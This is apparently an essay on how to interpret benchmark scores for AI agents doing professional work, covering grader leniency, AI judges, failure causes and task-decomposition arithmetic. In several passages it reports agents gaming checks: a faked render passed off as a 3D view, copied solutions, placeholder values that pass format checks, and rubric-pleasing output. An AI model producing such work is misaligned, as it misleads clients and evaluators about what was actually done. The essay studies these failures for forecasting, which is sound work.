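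These doubts matter more for the 41.3% that Fable 5.2 scored in November 2026 than for the original 2.5%. If graders in a hurry miss defects in attractive work, the newer score is too high. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2 and five other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the RLI's graders were lenient, but people who have to use the work may be stricter than people who only grade it.

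### Why an AI judge accepted too much

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for the RLI. The judge is an agent that opens both deliverables, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, close to the human figure of 3.3%. Then it applied the judge to two models that the judge had not seen:

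| | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and the human graders accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be an identical order). It is therefore useful for deciding which of two models is better, but not for estimating how many projects either can complete. It also exaggerates the trend, since its acceptance rate rose about sixfold from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, while the human rate rose two and a half times.

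The floor-plan commission shows how such errors can arise. GPT-5.5 made its picture of the bathroom with an image generator, while its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. Anyone who opened only the picture would think the work was finished, but a client would discover the problem when asking for a view from the other side of the room. To detect the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, look at the geometry from several sides and compare it with the picture. According to the Center, today's agents are worst at operating such software, so an AI judge tends to miss the faults that an AI worker could not avoid.

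The calibration could not solve this problem, because a single threshold can make the total number of acceptances correct for the old models, whose errors were often obvious, without making the judge better at recognising bad work that looks good. The critic agent may have made the problem worse. If an agent revises its work until an AI critic approves it, a second AI with the same weaknesses as the critic is more likely to accept it. The Center doesn't report testing this explanation.

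AI judges do better with narrow questions. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol checked one criterion at a time and agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the 278 criteria that humans had also graded. Its grades for whole tasks are less reliable than this figure suggests, because a typical task has seven or eight criteria and failing any one of them fails the task. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

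A strict rubric can also reject useful work. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, which would satisfy someone who only wanted a place to eat. But only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent had not named the files it relied on.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Automatic tests of code can be too lenient as well as too strict. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of people who maintain the benchmark's software projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.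 LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the rejected share varied between half and two-thirds depending on the model.

Maintainers might reject many human-written changes too, so METR included some in the sample and adjusted for how often maintainers rejected them. The result was still about half. The Decoder notes that many of the rejected changes failed to fix the underlying problem, so the objections weren't only about style.

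METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their code after criticism, as human developers do. A better reading is that about half of the passing changes were good enough as first drafts. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. However, according to daily.dev's summary of the study, some weaker evidence suggests that quality as judged by maintainers improves more slowly than the benchmark score.

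The same benchmark therefore rejects some correct code and accepts a lot of code that nobody would use. For the models METR examined, accepting unusable code was probably the larger error. Halving the passes would take 40 points off a score of 80%, while the flawed problems OpenAI found could have lowered the score by at most 16 points.

### How to count cheating

Agents sometimes pass a task by cheating, for instance by copying the solution, and how the evaluator counts those runs can change the result substantially. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and they differed only in how METR scored the cheating. Counting cheating runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.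 The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a larger difference than one would expect between a model and its successor.

A forecast of what clients will accept should count cheating as failure, since a new commission has no existing solution to copy. That may underestimate the model's capability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids assuming that the agent would have failed, but the remaining tasks may be the ones that were easy to do honestly.

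It is not always clear what counts as cheating. GPT-5.5's access to an image generator was not itself a problem, and some of the first RLI agents were instructed to use one where a project needed it. The bathroom picture was a fake because the client would take it for a view of the 3D model. Using the same tool for a logo commission would have been legitimate.

### Four checks before using a score

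The checks are in this order because each one makes the next easier to interpret. An architect could run them on a few old commissions.

1. **Rerun the failures with more time and budget.** Keep the model the same, and repeat some runs without the extra resources to see how much the results vary by chance. If extra resources turn failures into successes, raise the estimate of what current models can do. If a published rise in scores coincided with a better setup, lower the estimate of how fast the models themselves are improving.

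2. **Give a human the same tools.** A professional should attempt the project on the agent's desktop, with the same brief and without asking the client anything. If the professional fails too, the task or the setup is at fault, and the agent's failure is no reason to lower the forecast. If the professional finds the job straightforward, the failure is real evidence of a present limit.

3. **Open the files.** For the floor plan, this means measuring some walls and comparing the render with the 3D model. A fake render or a copied solution should lower the forecast even if the graders accepted it. A good drawing that the agent saved in the wrong format should raise it, because a better prompt or a critic could probably fix that.

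4. **Grade a sample by hand.** The sample should include both accepted and rejected work, since graders can be wrong about either. Suppose an AI judge accepts 40 of an agent's 100 floor plans. An architect checks 20 of those and rejects eight, so only about 24 of the 40 are likely to be acceptable. The architect then checks 20 of the 60 rejected plans and finds one that a client would have taken, which suggests about three good plans among the 60. The estimate falls from 40% to about 27%.

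## Finding the cause of failure in design and office work

Two agents can fail the same commission for reasons that call for very different forecasts, so a forecaster has to find the cause of each failure. An agent that delivers no 3D model because its computer has no modelling program may succeed as soon as someone installs one. If the agent has the program but doesn't notice that its 3D model looks amateurish, the problem is harder to fix.

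### What the RLI's failure categories describe

Mazeika and colleagues started from the graders' written justifications in about 400 evaluations of RLI projects. They grouped similar complaints into four categories and assigned each deliverable to one or more of them:

| Category | Share of deliverables | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
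| Incomplete | 35.7% | truncated videos, missing source files |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | empty files, unusable formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | a house whose appearance changes from one 3D view to the next |

The shares add up to 113.7% because the categories overlap. The true overlap may be larger, since graders had limited time for each project and may not have noted every fault. They also could not assess the animation in a video file that did not open. The 45.6% for poor quality is therefore best read as a minimum. Some of the corrupted or incomplete projects would still have been poor work with complete, working files, so one cannot add those two shares and conclude that about half of the projects would otherwise have succeeded.

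The categories describe symptoms, and one symptom can have several causes. The eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes could have come from a generator that makes only short clips, an agent that ran out of time, or an agent that never watched the result. A better video tool would help in the first case, a longer time limit in the second, and a critic in the third.

Agents in 2025 matched professionals on only a few projects, including some sound effects, logos, advertising images, written reports and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues observe that the main difficulty in such projects is processing text or creating an image, which the models did comparatively well.

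### A ring and an advertisement

By July 2026 some failures had become much smaller. In one RLI commission, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, in place of its roughly rectangular emerald-cut stone. The client supplies a photograph and a table of specifications and expects a new 3D model with photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier AIs. But on closer examination, the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, had a simple rounded shape that the Center considered low-effort and unprofessional.

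The automation rate doesn't reflect this improvement, because a ring with bad prongs fails just as a shapeless one does. The finished images also don't show what caused the remaining fault. The agent may not have known how a jeweller would shape the prongs, may not have looked at them closely, or may have looked and found nothing wrong.

In another commission, the agent has to make an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for Skyline Tree Services, given only a recording of the voice-over. It has to invent all the visuals, explain how the company cares for trees, and build trust in the brand. According to the Center, newer models produced noticeably better visuals, with smoother motion that followed the audio more closely. It still judged that Fable 5's video was not good enough to deliver as finished work.

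Timing may have improved early because an agent can measure it. The agent can find when the speaker mentions safety and start the safety scene there, but it has no comparable way to measure whether the video makes a viewer trust the company. The Center did not test this explanation. The explanation would also fit the ring, because the specification table gave the agent measurements to work from, and good workmanship is harder to put in a table.

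Measurable requirements can also be hard to meet. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Udari Sehwag, one of the RLI's developers, gives the example of a window design that looks very pleasing but has the wrong dimensions. No client would pay for it. The floor-plan commission requires both accurate dimensions and a convincing picture, so it can fail on either.

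### Which design skills are weak

A finished project combines so many skills that it is hard to tell which failed. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tests the skills separately. Its 50 tasks use templates from a commercial design platform, with a record of every component's position, layer, font and colour.

Some of the tasks test whether a model can read an existing design by having it name a font, count the elements, or work out which layer is in front. Others require the model to make or edit something, such as completing a partial layout, removing text and restoring the background behind it, or adapting a design to a different page shape. The tasks also cover animation and vector graphics, which are images stored as instructions for drawing shapes.

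The developers counted a task as mostly solved if the best model scored above 95%, and as unsolved if it scored below 80%. They chose these thresholds with design experts, because someone usually has to correct even an error of a few pixels by hand.

The models tested in April 2026 included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. They could understand what a design was about, but reasoning about complex layouts, perceiving fine details of typography, writing faithful vector code and working out the timing of an animation remained largely unsolved. The models fell further short as tasks demanded more precision. Editing depends on the same skills, since a model that misjudges a font's size and spacing can't replace a word on a poster without leaving a visible patch.

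This matches the ring, where the general idea was right but a detail was wrong. However, the test gave every model the same fixed prompt for each task and did not let it work as an agent in a design program. An agent that can open the original file could look up the font's name instead of recognising it from a picture. The models are also several generations old. The results are good evidence of where perception was weak in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence of what an agent can do now.

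### When an office tries to automate its own tasks

Hong and colleagues ran six leading models on five categories of Epoch AI's regular work, including planning research projects, and judged the output by the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The two best models averaged 65%.

Despite the 65% score, Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Models may also be less than 65% of the way to automating this work, because they may have met the easier criteria first. For example, they could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

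The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgement or inferring a pattern from examples. In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it produced a graph with too much information to communicate anything well. Epoch AI's designer produced a clean, simple chart. Since the model had the examples, missing information can't fully explain the result.

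GPT-6 Astra made two errors in the pilot experiment described in the previous section. It first set the token budget too low, a mistake anyone could make. It then treated the missing answers as a discovery about the models. The second error is more serious, because GPT-6 Astra had data showing that many runs had returned nothing, and a researcher who saw that would first suspect the setup.

Hong and colleagues removed the basic chart task from the collection because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. For a basic chart, unlike the failed graphic, the request largely determines what a good result looks like.

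Removing the task also affects the score. If the developers remove whatever models can do, the average score on the remaining tasks will rise slowly even when progress is fast. The same caution applies to the November follow-up, in which Hong found that no model met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Forecasters who use these reports should count the removed tasks as well as the score on the remaining ones.

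### Five causes and how fast they yield

Most of the failures so far have one or more of five causes: missing tools, missing context, weak self-checking, weak perception and weak judgement of quality.

A missing tool is usually the quickest cause of failure to fix. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight building-engineering projects that practitioners had already completed, such as calibrating a model of a building's heat flows. When the agents had clear instructions, 30 of 143 runs failed. An AI grader blamed 11 failures on the environment and 19 on the agents. In one project, the GPT agents had no network connection and could not reach the weather service they needed. Another project required EnergyPlus, a program that simulates buildings. The GPT agents used simplified models instead, while the Claude agents searched the computer, found an installed copy and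 scored 100 in every run with clear instructions.

Agents can hide the fact that they lacked a tool they needed. In the weather project, nine runs filled the required files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks and earned 50 points out of 100. Someone who read only the scores would have wrongly concluded that the agents did half of the work.

Agents also can't always operate the programs they have, though they are gradually improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. For design work, the time saved may matter as much as the higher score, because the agent can use it for another round of corrections.

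A model that lacks context can appear to lack ability. Jiang and colleagues kept three versions of each request: the engineer's first description, a structured version written after an AI reviewer had asked about everything unclear, and the structured version with the engineer's advice added. On seven of the projects, replacing the first description with the structured version raised the average score from 27 to 75 and the success rate from 5% to 76%.

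This large gain makes the agents look less capable with an ordinary request than they were. Many had done reasonable work but delivered it in a form that the scoring script could not check, such as one file containing seven days of data instead of seven files. In the weather project, all nine Claude runs retrieved the right data but failed because they left out coordinate columns that nobody had asked for. A human client would have requested the columns and received them a minute later. The gain ranged from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 62 for the much cheaper Haiku 5.5. Stronger models may be better at guessing what a client has left out, although eight projects are too few to establish that.

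Supplying context doesn't require a newer model, but it takes time. The engineers spent a median of 65 minutes on each structured request, compared with 8 to 160 hours to do the project themselves.

With the engineers' advice, the average score fell from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. In the heat-pump project, 15 of the 18 runs that received the engineer's workflow followed it step by step and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven other runs examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found a way of operating in the cold that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5. Jiang and colleagues suggest that advice helps when it states requirements and checks, and can hurt when it prescribes a method.

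Expert guidance is therefore useful for diagnosing failures, provided that evaluators add requirements and methods separately. If the agent succeeds when given a fuller list of requirements, it could do the work but did not know what the client wanted. If it succeeds when given instructions on method, it lacked a skill or professional knowledge. If neither helps, the failure has another cause.

Weak self-checking has been harder to fix. The Center for AI Safety still used a critic agent to make up for it in July, and Astra's misreading of its failed runs shows that the problem persisted in a model released in September. A critic can report only the faults that it can perceive and recognise as faults, so its usefulness depends on the two remaining causes.

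Models have quickly improved at at least one perceptual skill, locating items on a screen. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* cites OpenAI's figure of 92.7% for Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill. Clicking the right button requires less precision than noticing that two lines of type are slightly out of alignment, so the score doesn't show that models can now do the typography tasks too.

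Deganutti and colleagues designed some of their tasks to isolate perception. The model receives a design as an image, as structured data listing the components, or as both. A model that answers correctly from the data but wrongly from the image can reason about the layout but does not perceive it well. Animation results are harder to interpret because Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted video, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did not and received a series of stills instead. Those two models may answer a question about motion poorly because the stills left out what happened between them.

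Judgement of quality is the hardest of the five to track, because a model's measured progress depends on who is judging. Models can now make the basic chart but not the graphic in Epoch AI's style. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. The model scored 6.2 percentage points more than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test with projects from consulting, finance and design. The gain is encouraging, but the figure comes from the company selling the model and does not separate design from the other fields.

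For the ring, five small experiments could distinguish the causes. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tools | Install the 3D program that the professional used | The agent now models proper prongs |
| Missing context | Add the client's expectations about the prongs to the brief | The prongs meet those expectations, with no advice on method |
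| Weak self-checking | Return the files in a new session and ask for a list of faults | The agent finds and repairs the prongs without a hint |
| Weak perception | Supply an enlarged view of the prongs, or their measurements | The agent notices the fault only now |
| Weak judgement | Show the agent's prongs beside the professional's, enlarged and unlabelled, and ask which a client would prefer | The agent describes the difference correctly but prefers the worse ones |

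The professional made acceptable prongs from the original brief, so a good jeweller evidently did not need the additional sentence. If adding it helps the agent, the brief was probably adequate and the agent lacked knowledge that jewellers take for granted. In Epoch AI's office, the same result would more likely mean that the agent lacked context, because a long-serving designer knows things about the organisation that people leave out of their requests.

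A single success after any of these changes could also be luck. Running the unchanged commission several more times shows how often the agent gets the prongs right anyway.

### Could some of these failures be permanent?

Taste is the limit most likely to last. Designers can often see that a chart is too crowded but can't state a rule that would have prevented it, so they can't write one into a brief or a grading script. Deganutti and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out two aspects of design that are similarly hard to specify. Standards keep changing across cultures and platforms, and good work often depends on the client's brand, so there is rarely one correct solution.

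It is also hard to train a model on work that is hard to check. In The College Fix's *Far from human level*, Sun, a developer of Agents' Last Exam, explains that data from highly repetitive work are easier to collect, verify and train on. Sun therefore expects routine occupations to be disrupted first and jobs with many decisions to be disrupted later. A design commission produces little data of this kind. The client may accept the work or ask for changes, often without explaining why, and the next client may want the opposite.

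Finally, people learn on the job. A new employee who submits a cluttered chart gets it back with comments, and their next chart is usually better. A model starts its next job without the benefit of such comments unless someone has saved them where it can read them or used them in training.

In 2025, agents matched professionals on some logos and advertising images, which depend heavily on taste, but failed at floor plans, where much of the result is measurable. This is a problem for the argument that agents fail because they lack taste. For many projects, precision seems to have been the greater obstacle. The argument is stronger if it is about a particular client's taste. Many different logos might satisfy a new business, but Epoch AI wanted a chart that looked like its other charts.

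Newer models also show more of what people would call taste. One Useful Thing's newsletter article *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how its author, who had early access to Fable 5.2, asked it for the most impressive thing it could make. The model produced a video in one attempt, and the author thought it showed the creativity and judgement of a human expert making a film with code alone. However, the model could choose a subject and form that suited it, which a client's brief would not allow. The article also finds that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. If so, they may also be harder to specify in a brief or a training signal.

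Models can be trained on tasks that have no single correct answer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans by rewarding them according to a rubric. The approach could extend to design, but the RLI's developers found designs that met a rubric and still fell short of professional standards. A model trained on such a rubric might learn to produce more of them. Success in design depends on whether someone can write criteria that capture what clients object to.

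The claim that models do not learn from practice is the easiest to test, and in July 2026 the evidence supported it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign of learning in models that played the same board game repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the test. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision should not hold them back. An agent plays the opening part of the game ten times and can keep notes. Each play would take an experienced person two to four hours. The agent's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it reaches in the better of its last two games. In the first experiments, scores stayed roughly flat and well below an expert's.

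Then GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Epoch AI now finds that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. The human scores come from 13 paid participants who played under similar conditions.

Passing the median human does not prove that a model learns from game to game, because a stronger model might play better from the first game. To test for learning, Epoch AI compared the scores of agents given ten games with those of agents given only two. Around the end of July, the extra games brought no measurable benefit or even lowered scores. By October, about three months later, Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained between two and three. These gains are better evidence of learning than the comparison with humans.

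Astra's jump involved a card that lets a player avoid much of the planning the game normally requires. The best human player had found the same trick, but Epoch AI wanted to measure broader learning, so it banned the card and published a score for Astra without it. The setup may also have caused some of the earlier failure. When Epoch AI had the software condense the conversation sooner, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Fable 5's fell by 11.9. An outside audit concluded that the test did not bring out all the learning models were capable of.

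The limit still exists. Up to September, letting agents play 18 games instead of ten had little further effect. A board game also gives much clearer feedback than a client does, because its rules don't change and the player can find out which objectives count.

Still, anyone who assumed in July that agents would not improve with practice would have had to revise the forecast by October. The arguments for a lasting limit justify expecting slower progress on a particular client's preferences than on tools or timing, where better software and clearer measurements can help directly. They don't justify forecasting that agents will never overcome the limit.

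Epoch AI's method for the board game would also work for its charts. An agent could design ten charts for the same client, receive the designer's corrections after each, and keep notes. A second agent would get only the tenth request. If the first agent's tenth draft needed at least as many corrections as the second agent's draft, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting limit than one cluttered chart.

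## Splitting a project into steps

Task decomposition is one way to estimate how often an agent would complete a whole ring commission, which can't be determined just from knowing why it gets the prongs wrong. The method is to divide the job into steps, estimate how often the agent gets each one right, and combine the estimates. The arithmetic also explains how an agent can do most of a project well and still rarely deliver anything a client would accept.

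### The product rule

Suppose a job has two steps and the agent gets each right in 90% of runs. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the other, the agent completes both in 81% of runs (0.9 × 0.9). Each further independent step with the same success rate multiplies the result by 0.9. In general, a job with n independent steps, each with a success rate of p, has an overall success rate of pⁿ.

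With 20 steps, the rule gives:

| Success per step | Success for the whole job |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once a model's step accuracy is high, a small improvement greatly increases the length of task it can complete. An agent that is 95% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 14 steps, and one that is 99% accurate has an even chance of completing 69. These figures assume constant accuracy, which the paper reports that real models do not maintain over a long task.

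Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact chance that every step succeeds, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each rate is measured in runs where all the earlier steps succeeded. Forecasters usually measure steps separately, for example by testing an agent's drawing on one set of jobs and its rendering on another, so they have to assume the steps are independent.

### Running the rule backwards on the RLI

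The rule also works in reverse. If an agent completes a job of n steps with probability P, the implied success rate per step is the nth root of P. The RLI does not divide its projects into steps, so any value of n is an assumption. With 20 steps, the rise in the automation rate from 2.5% to Fable 5's 15.8% means the failure rate per step fell from about 17% to 9%. Halving the failure rate again would raise the automation rate to about 41%.

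Other assumptions about n give:

| Assumed steps | Failure per step at 2.5% | Failure per step at 15.8% | Automation rate after another halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 31% | 43% |
| 10 | 31% | 17% | 41% |
| 20 | 17% | 9% | 41% |
| 50 | 7% | 4% | 40% |

The implied failure rates depend heavily on n, but the last column hardly changes, because halving small failure rates has roughly the same effect as taking the square root of the success rate for the whole job. The square root of 2.5% is 15.8%, and the square root of 15.8% is about 40%.

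Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, which is close to the value in the last column. That score would be close for almost any n, so it doesn't confirm that the projects have 20 steps. The calculation also can't show when another halving will come.

The number of steps matters much more when a forecaster starts from measured step scores. At 95% per step, an agent would complete 77% of five-step jobs, 36% of 20-step jobs and 8% of 50-step jobs. Someone who splits "draw the walls" into four smaller steps therefore has to measure the success rate of those smaller steps. Keeping the old rate while increasing n would lower the forecast even though neither the job nor the agent has changed.

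### Errors that come together

If an agent gets each of two steps right in 90% of runs, it completes both in 90% of runs if the failures always coincide and in 80% if they never do. With 20 steps at 95% each, it could complete all of them in anywhere from 0% to 95% of runs. The 36% in the table is the value for independent steps.

In practice, failures tend to coincide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were linked. They conclude that accurate probabilities for single steps do not yield an accurate probability for the whole task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a simple estimate based on the step number.

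Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the product rule directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. They generated artificial sets of online services, called worlds, each with a series of up to 20 connected subtasks. In one subtask, a nightly data transfer fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it.

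Nineteen models passed 92.9% of the subtasks when they attempted each one on its own. Multiplying the pass rates for single subtasks predicted the result for chains of two almost exactly, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the same method predicted 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4%. Wan and colleagues calculated the prediction separately for each model and world, so differences between strong and weak models can't explain the gap.

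Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an agent can skip some of the work, because the grading script for a chain checks only the final subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. The median successful run on the longest chains made just 14 calls to the services, so the real number of steps was probably below 20. The second is that a model that can handle the early subtasks in a world can usually handle the later ones too. Wan and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so the 33-point gap is best treated as an upper limit on how much linked errors help. The 74.4% also covers only nine worlds, and it drops to 60.9% when two more are included in which no model ever passed the longest chain.

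The failures were concentrated too. In 77% of the failed runs on the nine worlds, the agent did all the work in the services correctly but then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer. Two worlds accounted for 167 of these 169 runs. Subtracting a fixed percentage from every forecast for delivery errors would therefore be a mistake, because the other seven worlds had almost none.

When errors come together like this, the product of separately measured rates is too low, and a forecast based on it is too pessimistic.

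### Errors that the agent repairs

The product is also too low if the step scores come from first attempts and the agent can fix its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, notices half of its errors, and retries those steps once with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 94.5%, and for 20 steps the overall rate rises from 12% to 32%. If it noticed every error, the overall rate would be 82%.

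Agents often don't act on evidence of their own errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents later saw or wrote contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

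These figures make recovery look rarer than it is, because the sample contains only failed runs and so excludes agents that noticed a mistake and went on to succeed. The study is more informative about second attempts. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after going back to an earlier point. Retries therefore succeed less often than independent attempts would, and the 82% above is too high.

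### Steps and projects of unequal difficulty

Many forecasters will have only an average score for the steps. Using that average makes the forecast too optimistic when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose the average over 20 steps is 95%, but the agent succeeds at 19 of them 99% of the time and at one only 19% of the time. It completes 16% of the jobs, not the 36% that the average suggests.

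The hard step is the bottleneck. Making the other 19 steps perfect would raise the result only from 16% to 19%, while improving the hard step to 99% would raise the result to 82%. For the floor plan, better furniture layouts would hardly matter while the 3D model was usually unusable.

Differences between projects have the opposite effect. If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half of its 20-step projects and 80% in the other half, it completes about 41% of the projects overall. Averaging the step rates first gives 89.5% per step and a prediction of only 11%. Different types of project, such as logos and construction drawings, should therefore have separate estimates.

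A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks, as it did in Google's test of Android app development. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) reports five runs on each of 30 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 28.0% of the runs. It failed 19 tasks all five times and passed six tasks all five times. If every run had had a 28% chance of passing, we would expect it to fail about six tasks all five times and pass none all five times.

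The archive also has a completion rate, which measures how close a run came to a full solution. Astra averaged 82.2% overall and above 90% on seven of the 19 tasks it never passed. Its five conversions of Habo, a habit-tracking app, to Android were 99% complete on average, but all of them failed the tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable, which had the second-highest pass rate, got the same result. This could mean that neither model can do one part of the conversion, or that the task has a faulty test of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A few more runs would be unlikely to produce a success in either case.

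### From most of the criteria to all of them

The same arithmetic applies to grading criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026) reported results on 120 legal tasks written by the legal software company Harvey. Fable 5 had a rubric pass rate of 93.6% but fully passed 14.2% of the tasks. Of the 28 models tested, 13 did not fully pass any.

If the criteria were independent, one could work out how many of them would produce each model's full-pass rate. For the four models that met more than 90% of the criteria, the answers are similar:

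| Model | Rubric pass rate | Full-pass rate | Implied number of independent criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 7.5% | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0% | 7.5% | 27 |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.1% | 5.0% | 29 |

The last column gives an effective number of criteria, and the actual rubrics may well be longer. If a model's misses cluster in a few tasks, more tasks remain free of errors, so the effective number is lower than the real one. The effective number is more useful than a guess about n because it comes from results. With 29 effective criteria, a model that met 97% of them would fully pass about 41% of tasks. That forecast could fail if the last 3% were a different kind of error from those that models have already overcome. The effective number is also a rough estimate, since 7.5% of 120 tasks is only nine tasks.

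AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, has an even lower full-pass rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts in data science, product management and corporate strategy spent months developing its 91 tasks. The tasks belong to four multi-week projects and require deliverables such as financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups. The agent has to find what it needs in nearly 2,000 source files, which contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of them contradictory.

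When the test came out in June 2026, Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate, but it met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. The 65% that Hong and colleagues measured at Epoch AI was also an average over criteria.

Artificial Analysis also worked out the smallest set of files that a model must read to meet each criterion. The best group of models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the prompt and about 40% of those that required five or more files. The drop was larger for weaker models. If reading each file were a separate step, a fall from 55% to 40% over five files would imply a success rate of about 94% per file. This estimate is rough, because criteria that draw on many files may also be harder in other ways.

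The types of failure change as models improve. Weaker models most often missed relevant files, handed in something unusable, or delivered nothing. Stronger models more often left some requirement unmet, including requirements hidden in the source files. Incorrect or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common at every level. These comparisons use shares of each group's failures. Missed requirements make up a larger share for stronger models because the cruder failures have become rarer, and stronger models don't necessarily miss more requirements than weaker models do.

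Repair probably explains some of the difference in presentation. On average, Fable 5 looked at images of its own work 21 times per task, and Opus 4.8 12 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked about once in ten tasks and often submitted files it had never viewed. The two models that checked most were also the two best at presentation, although stronger models may simply be better at both.

The 3% figure is from June 2026. Newer models, led by Claude Sonnet 5.5, have since taken the top places on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. The leaderboard ranks models by an Elo rating that combines the rubric pass rate with comparisons between models, so readers can't calculate a current full-pass rate from it.

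### Faults in the joins

The tasks in AA-Briefcase share files, but a model starts each one afresh and never has to build on its own earlier work. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on projects that require this. Its 11 professional projects, in fields such as law, auditing and interior design, were reconstructed with 13 experts. Each has 6 to 21 subtasks. The agent keeps its files from one subtask to the next, and new documents and client feedback arrive along the way. An AI judge scores the work after each subtask and then scores the final package.

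All seven agents scored lower on the final package than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100. The leader, Claude Opus 5, averaged 79.8 on the subtasks and 65.0 on the final package. The drop was larger in the interior design project, where the agent reviews and coordinates a design as the client's wishes change. The seven agents averaged 82 on its subtasks and 57 on its final package.

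In that project, the client decided to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded the new requirement but left the dressing table in its final list of decisions. In a financial project, GLM 5.2 noted a corrected payment in the workbook's change log but left the old amount in the schedule used for the calculations. A grader who checked only whether the agent had recorded the change would have passed both.

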